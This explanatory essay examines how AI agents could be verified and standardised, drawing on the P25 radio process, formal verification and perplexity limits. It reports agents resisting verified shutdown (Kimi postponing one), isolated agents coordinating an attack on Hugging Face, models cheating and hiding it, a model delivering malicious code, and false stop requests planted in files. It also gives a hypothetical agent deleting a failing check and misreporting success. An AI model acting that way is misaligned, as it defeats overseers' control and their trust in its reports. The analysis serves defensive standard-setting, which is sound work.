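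Researchers have proved safety properties of small neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a method they used on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 artificial neurons. Because the inputs were quantities such as distance and speed, the researchers could state exactly which advice was wrong in which situation. A large language model has billions of parameters, and nobody has a formula that separates harmful text from harmless text.

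The filter proof avoids that difficulty because it concerns addresses rather than the content of messages. But the filter would not have prevented the attack in the UK AISI test if the approved list had included GitHub, where the maintainer kept the project. Many programming tasks need GitHub, so leaving it off the list would make the agent much less useful.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from software to an AI system's effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can establish a limit on the probability of harm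 without ruling harm out.

For an agent that controls the chlorine in a town's water, the world model would describe how pumps, valves and doses change the water over time. The specification could be that chlorine never exceeds 4 milligrams per litre at any tap. Before each change, the verifier would have to prove that the agent's plan keeps chlorine within the limit, and the plant would reject any plan without a proof.

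Andrew Dickson (2024) gives the main objections in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Proofs provide strong guarantees only about symbolic systems, such as computer programs. The most worrying threats from AI involve things like human bodies and societies, which are too complex to model accurately enough. Even with a good model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions, which is rarely practical.

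A safety property can also be hard to specify. Chlorine has a measurable limit, but a chatbot can harm someone by encouraging a delusion or by persuading them of something false. People can recognise many such cases but can't write a rule that covers them all.

Dalrymple and colleagues do not assume a perfect world model. It can include uncertainty, and they describe weaker and stronger versions of each component. This is a fair reply, but the uncertainty limits the final guarantee. Suppose engineers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their model of the water system is badly wrong. If it is right, the verifier has proved that the chance of a dangerous dose is at most one in a million. The most they can claim overall is:

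1/1,000 + 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000

Almost all the remaining risk comes from possible error in the model. A stronger proof would hardly reduce that risk, and better measurements of the pipes would help more.

Defenders can also answer that a specification can forbid a wider, simpler class of actions that includes the harmful ones, as the hospital's filter does, without having to define harm. This makes the system less useful, but someone can check the rule. The tradeoff is a good one for an agent in a water plant, which needs only a few kinds of action. For a general chatbot, a simple rule strict enough to prevent harmful persuasion would probably prevent most conversation as well.

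AI has already made proofs much easier to produce, as the 123 libraries show, and could also help engineers write world models and specifications. People would still have to judge whether the models match the real plant and the specifications cover the real harm, because a proof checker can't do that.

### The dispute over perplexity

Broad safety properties are so hard to verify for the most capable models that some developers have considered limiting capability instead. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Next Web's report *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

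Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers show it a passage one word at a time (or one part of a word) and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. For N words with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the formula is:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2), or 4. This is the same perplexity as choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

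This test has some of the advantages of the radio sensitivity test. Two laboratories with the same model and the same text should get almost the same number, and the test takes little compute compared with thousands of long agent tasks. The laboratories would have to agree on the text and on a common unit, since models divide words into parts differently.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Companies normally want a high score on a capability test, but under a limit they would want their models to look less capable. A company could train a model to predict text slightly worse while keeping its other skills.

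Kaplan also warned that the limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results. This can make a model better at programming or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. It also encourages shortcuts, which was the problem in Google's experiment.

Kaplan's objections seem strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure, though it could still be useful alongside tests of what models can do. Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how a model uses that capability. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent, although the later model is presumably at least as capable. A company that reached one of OpenAI's proposed limits would still have to show that its safeguards worked. For an agent with internet access, 100 scenarios without an attack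 would still be consistent with an attack rate as high as one in 33 tasks.

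## Two AI requirements taken through a P25-style process

Suppose a hospital, a bank and a charity for job seekers bring two requests to an AI version of the P25 User Needs Working Group. The first is that every AI agent must stop when an authorised person tells it to and record its actions in a common format. The second is that an agent must not deceive the person it works for. The P25 method should suit the first request fairly well, because stopping and recording depend mostly on how an agent connects to other systems, whereas deception depends on how the agent behaves.

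| Step | Stop and record | No deception |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | Works | Works with changes, because people often don't know that an agent deceived them |
| Rank it | Works with changes, because no users' committee exists | Works with changes, for the same reason |
| Draft the text | Works | Fails for the whole need, works for a narrow part of it |
| Ballot it | Works | Works, with a harder argument over the pass mark |
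| Users' final vote | Works with changes, because someone must create the committee | Works with the same change, and matters more |
| Test and certify | Works for the stop channel, fails for the model's willingness to stop | Fails as proof of honesty, works with changes for a limited claim |

### Who asks for a stop command

The hospital could state its need in one sentence: "Any agent we run must stop when the duty manager tells it to, and leave a record our own staff can read." Deployers already make similar requests. NIST asked in early 2026 how to secure AI agents and received more than 80 substantive comments. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) found that many commenters wanted each agent to have its own identity, limited permissions and a way to cancel its access at machine speed.

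The AI Act supports the request for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires automatic logs, and Article 14 requires a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. However, *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) points out that the Act does not settle who may order a suspension, on what evidence, or when the system may start again.

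Other laws and policies contain even less about stopping AI systems. Perez examined 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported AI incidents, and they found no stop in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 he kept for analysis. When an agent could have been stopped but wasn't, the missing element was mostly technical capacity, which a standard can supply, rather than legal authority.

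Ranking the need is harder because no one in AI does the Steering Committee's job. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* offers listening sessions and requests for comment, but describes the standards as "industry-led".

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) governs the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to connect to tools and data. It had 146 members in February, including JPMorgan Chase and American Express, which had just joined. Large deployers therefore have a voice in the foundation, but few of the new members obviously represent the people agents affect.

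### The parts a drafting group could use

A task group could build on several existing standards listed in *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post on agent identity. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. SPIFFE gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. WIMSE, a newer effort, extends this to tasks that pass through several systems.

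These standards matter for recording what an agent did as well as for stopping it. Employees often give an agent their own password, and the log then records the agent's actions as the employee's. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, NIST's project would examine logs that trace each action to the agent and then to the person who gave it authority.

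Much about agent identity remains open. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the concept paper for that project, asked whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, and how to issue and cancel its keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed the concept paper on 27 October with a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026).

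Opinions differ on how crowded the field is. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) describes a "land grab" among protocols for communication, tools, payments and identity. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) found less direct duplication than people might expect at two of the main internet standards bodies. For example, one group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is working only on how a website can check which automated program is visiting it.

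The competition matters because a company whose design becomes the standard gains a lasting advantage, as Wallsten and Oh Lam warn. A committee could limit that advantage by standardising only the stop message and the record, and letting companies choose the underlying protocols.

### A sample clause and its test

An AI model only proposes actions, such as sending an email, and an ordinary program carries them out. That program is the "host program" in the clause below.

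> When the host program receives a stop command with a valid signature from an authorised operator, it shall within two seconds:
>
> (a) block every new action by the agent or any agent it has started, except the steps the manual lists for reaching a safe state;
>
> (b) cancel all access keys that those steps do not need; and
>
> (c) record the time, the agent's identity and version, the operator, the unfinished action and the state reached.
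>
> The host program shall do this whatever the model outputs.

The last sentence requires the stop mechanism to be outside the model. Several companies and groups that wrote to NIST wanted at least one layer of enforcement outside the model, and rejected "the model will refuse" as a security control.

Part (a) covers other agents because stopping one may leave the rest running. Perez describes an OpenAI test in July 2026 in which about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exception for a safe state comes from industries such as chemicals, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak that operators wanted to prevent.

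A laboratory could test the clause in four steps:

1. Replace the model with a script that ignores every stop command and keeps trying to act.
2. Connect the host program to stop consoles from three other companies, much as P25 laboratories test a trunked radio on three manufacturers' systems.
3. Send 3,000 valid stop commands at random moments, and 3,000 with forged or expired signatures.
4. Give the record to another company's software and ask it to reconstruct who did what.

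The product passes if it blocks every forbidden action within two seconds of a valid command, ignores every forged command, and produces a record that matches the laboratory's own. A second laboratory should get the same result. If there are no failures, the usual statistical bound would put the failure rate below 1 in 1,000 under the test conditions.

The certificate would cover only agents that stay inside their host program. Once outside it, an agent would not have to sign its messages or check for a stop command. Hugging Face detected and stopped the July intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. NIST's identity project also leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

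### Whether the model complies

The script in the test ignores every command, so passing doesn't show how a real model would react. That reaction still matters because a model may try to get around the host program to finish its task, and because many people run agents on their own computers with no separate stop channel.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) measured this willingness by inserting a stop request at ten points in each of 150 recorded tasks. The request came in six versions, ranging from a plain order to a warning about the budget. With seven models, this made 63,000 tests. Each model could have the controlling software check the request's signature before deciding what to do.

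The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without signatures. In another set, they hid 32 false stop requests in files and database results that the agent read while working. A good agent should ignore these requests. The results below are for Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
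|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Six of the seven models complied much more often when the signature check was in place. This is encouraging for the P25 method, because it suggests that a good interface standard can improve how models behave as well as how systems connect. The planted requests show why the signature also matters for rejecting fakes. Gemini rarely ignored a real request, but anyone who could insert a sentence into a file could usually stop the model.

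Signing the request to stop did not always make models comply. In the tests based on real programmers' sessions, about 61 per cent of the failures to stop came after the model had checked the request and learned that it was genuine. In one case Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then tried to postpone it because its work was finished but "unsubmitted". On the two sets of benchmark tasks, most models that failed to stop issued the next command without ever refusing, so a test that checked only for refusals would miss them.

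The rates also changed with the setting. Qwen failed to stop in 0.9 per cent of tests on one set of programming tasks and 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2. A certificate should therefore give the stop channel a pass or fail, and separately report how often the model stops when told to, and under which tasks and conditions.

### An agent that must not deceive

Anyone who has caught an agent in a lie can state this need. The bank might say, "It told us it had checked all the accounts, but it had checked only half." There is good evidence that the problem is common. Perez cites a UK AISI report from July 2026 in which every advanced model tested tried to cheat, and none reliably admitted to it.

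But many people won't know that an agent has deceived them, so a working group that waited for complaints would hear about only the clumsiest cases. Asking developers or deployers would fill only some of the gaps, because nobody in the supply chain sees the whole system, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026).

The phrase "the person it works for" also involves a less obvious choice about whom the rule protects. A shop's customer service agent works for the shop but talks to the customer. As written, the request would allow the agent to mislead the customer about a refund. A committee of deployers might accept that, but a consumer representative probably wouldn't.

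The P25 method fails at the drafting stage. Suppose an agent repairing a hospital's appointment software deletes an automatic check that keeps failing. If it then reports that all the remaining checks pass, its statement is true but clearly deceptive.

A clause against stating what the agent believes to be false would not cover this case, and nobody can reliably measure what a model believes. A clause against creating a false impression would cover it, but would also prohibit honest mistakes, and the test result would depend on who read the message. Radio engineers did not have these problems with signal strength because instruments can measure it reliably.

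The task group could draft something narrower by using the record from the stop clause:

> In its report on a task, the agent shall not claim any action or result that the host program's record contradicts. The report shall list every instruction the agent did not carry out, and every check or safeguard it changed or removed.

This clause catches the deleted check without anyone having to know what the model believed. It works only if the host program, not the model, writes the record.

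### A test for false reports

A laboratory could give the agent 1,000 tasks, many of them designed to make an honest report unwelcome. Some would be impossible, and others would offer a tempting shortcut. Two reviewers would compare each report with the record. If the committee wanted fewer than 1 per cent of reports to be false, it could set the pass mark at four false reports in 1,000. An agent whose true rate was exactly 1 per cent would pass only about 3 per cent of the time:

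P(4 or fewer false reports, if the true rate is 1%) ≈ 0.03

With a pass mark of five, the figure would be about 7 per cent, which is above the usual 5 per cent limit.

Developers could fairly object in the ballot that an agent with a true rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, would make five false reports on average and fail about 56 per cent of the time. A larger test would fail such agents less often but cost more. Standards committees normally deal with arguments like this, and the balloting step can handle it.

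A pass would support a claim such as "Version 4.1 misreported its recorded actions in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks like these." That is useful, but at 10,000 reports a day it would still allow almost 100 false ones. The test does not cover flattery used to get a bad plan approved, or false statements about the outside world, such as a wrong drug dose. A pass is also weak evidence of how an agent will behave in use if it recognised the test and behaved well for that reason.

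The users' final vote would be especially valuable here, because they asked for an agent that doesn't deceive and received a text about accurate reports of recorded actions. They could accept the text as better than nothing but refuse to let anyone sell it as an "honesty standard". P25's Steering Committee has this kind of control over the P25 label.

### How many models fit into one standards cycle

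A radio manufacturer can sell the same model for years, though new software may make the radio's old test results out of date. AI developers can have a newer model ready for testing within months. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July after a delay. By the end of October, less than five months after the first of these releases, UK AISI had tested Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos 5, and GPT-6 Astra.

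Suppose a developer releases a new model every five months:

| Standards cycle | Length | New models from one developer |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, from the Commission's first request (May 2023) to legal effect (October 2026) | 41 months | 8 |
| Usual maximum time between reviews of an American national standard | 60 months | 12 |
| P25 link layer encryption, from the first progress report (February 2018) to August 2026, still unfinished | 102 months | 20 |

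The counts are rough because the pace comes from two developers in one busy year. Even so, they are high enough that a committee should expect the model it first had in mind to be obsolete by the time it finishes the standard.

Products also change without being renamed. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it for everyone. It returned worldwide on 1 July with a new filter, according to Perez. A certificate issued on 9 June would have been out of date 22 days later.

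An agent can change even without an update, because it may store memories or adapt to the people and tools around it. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements.

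The two requirements need different rules for retesting. The stop test uses a script in place of the model, so its result still holds for a new model if the host program stays the same. The test for false reports measures the model itself, so it should be repeated for each new model. At $5 a task, a full test of 1,000 tasks would cost $5,000, little compared with the cost of developing a model. After a smaller change, such as a new filter, the laboratory could run 300 tasks and require no false reports. This would support the same 1 per cent limit, though a good agent would be more likely to fail by chance than in the full test.

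Certificates should also expire, perhaps after 12 months or when the model changes, whichever comes first. If a certificate lapses while the laboratory is busy, a deployer such as a hospital has to switch off a tool its staff rely on or run it without a certificate. A short grace period would help, except after a serious incident.

The committee could make the tests easier to revise by putting them in an annex, much as P25 keeps its sensitivity limits in a separate document. The clause on stopping might last ten years, while a small panel replaced the tasks in the annex every six months. But the panel could also use the annex to make a requirement weaker or stricter without the consensus that the main text needs. Users should therefore vote on any change to a pass mark and leave only the choice of tasks to the panel.

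### Changes to the process, and what they would cost

Affected people need enough seats to block a draft, which would mean eight if an AI steering committee copied P25's 21 seats and two-thirds rule. These members would also need pay, because people such as rejected job applicants have no employer to send them to standards meetings. Eight half-time members at $40,000 a year each would cost $320,000 before travel. Legitimacy is a harder problem, because a charity's staff may not share the views of the people they speak for. Fixed terms and several nominating bodies would reduce this problem but not remove it.

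Giving users the final vote would add some months to a process that is already late. Developers could also object that users might reject a sound text because it doesn't promise the impossible. Setting a deadline for the vote and requiring users to publish their reasons would partly address these concerns.

Withholding tests would depart further from P25, whose test procedures are public, but it would address a problem Biyani and colleagues note: test tasks can leak into a model's training data. Their method makes fresh tests easier to produce because it can insert a stop request into almost any recorded session. Outside AI judges also found the tests built from real programmers' sessions harder to recognise as tests.

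Developers can fairly complain that they can't find mistakes in a test they haven't seen. A laboratory could publish each set of tasks after retiring it, and let an independent reviewer hear appeals in the meantime. It would have to keep writing new tasks, since developers can see any task given to a model that runs on their own computers. Real sessions may also contain private code or personal information that someone has to remove.

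Incident reports could reveal needs that no user knows to state. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary guide from three American agencies, advises organisations that train or test advanced agents to accept reports from affected outsiders. It also defines a near miss, in which an agent almost escapes its operator's control. A working group could read these reports each quarter and turn repeated failures into proposed needs. Such work already attracts interest. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 400 people that will inform revised guidance on incidents.

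The main objection comes from developers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that broad reporting duties could bury serious incidents under trivial ones, and that companies will share less if what they share can trigger legal obligations. It favors voluntary channels for near misses. The concern is reasonable, and a standards group can address much of it by accepting reports without company names. But companies would probably be slowest to volunteer their most embarrassing incidents, so the group would also need reports from deployers and the public.

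Purchasing conditions would give the standards force, as grants and tenders did for P25. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect even voluntary NIST standards to end up in federal contracts, insurance terms and negligence cases. Buyers would pay somewhat more and might have fewer products to choose from. Small developers would find the tests harder to afford, and an app developers' association raised a similar worry with NIST. A public fund could pay for each small developer's first test.

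Tests also need to come before the requirements that depend on them. American agencies spent grants on P25 radios for years before anyone could test them properly, and a buyer of AI could repeat that mistake by demanding "certified honest" agents before a test for honesty exists. A hospital could instead require a tested stop channel as soon as laboratories offer the test. It could also ask developers to publish the number of false reports found and the tasks used, and set a pass mark only after several laboratories have shown that they get similar results.
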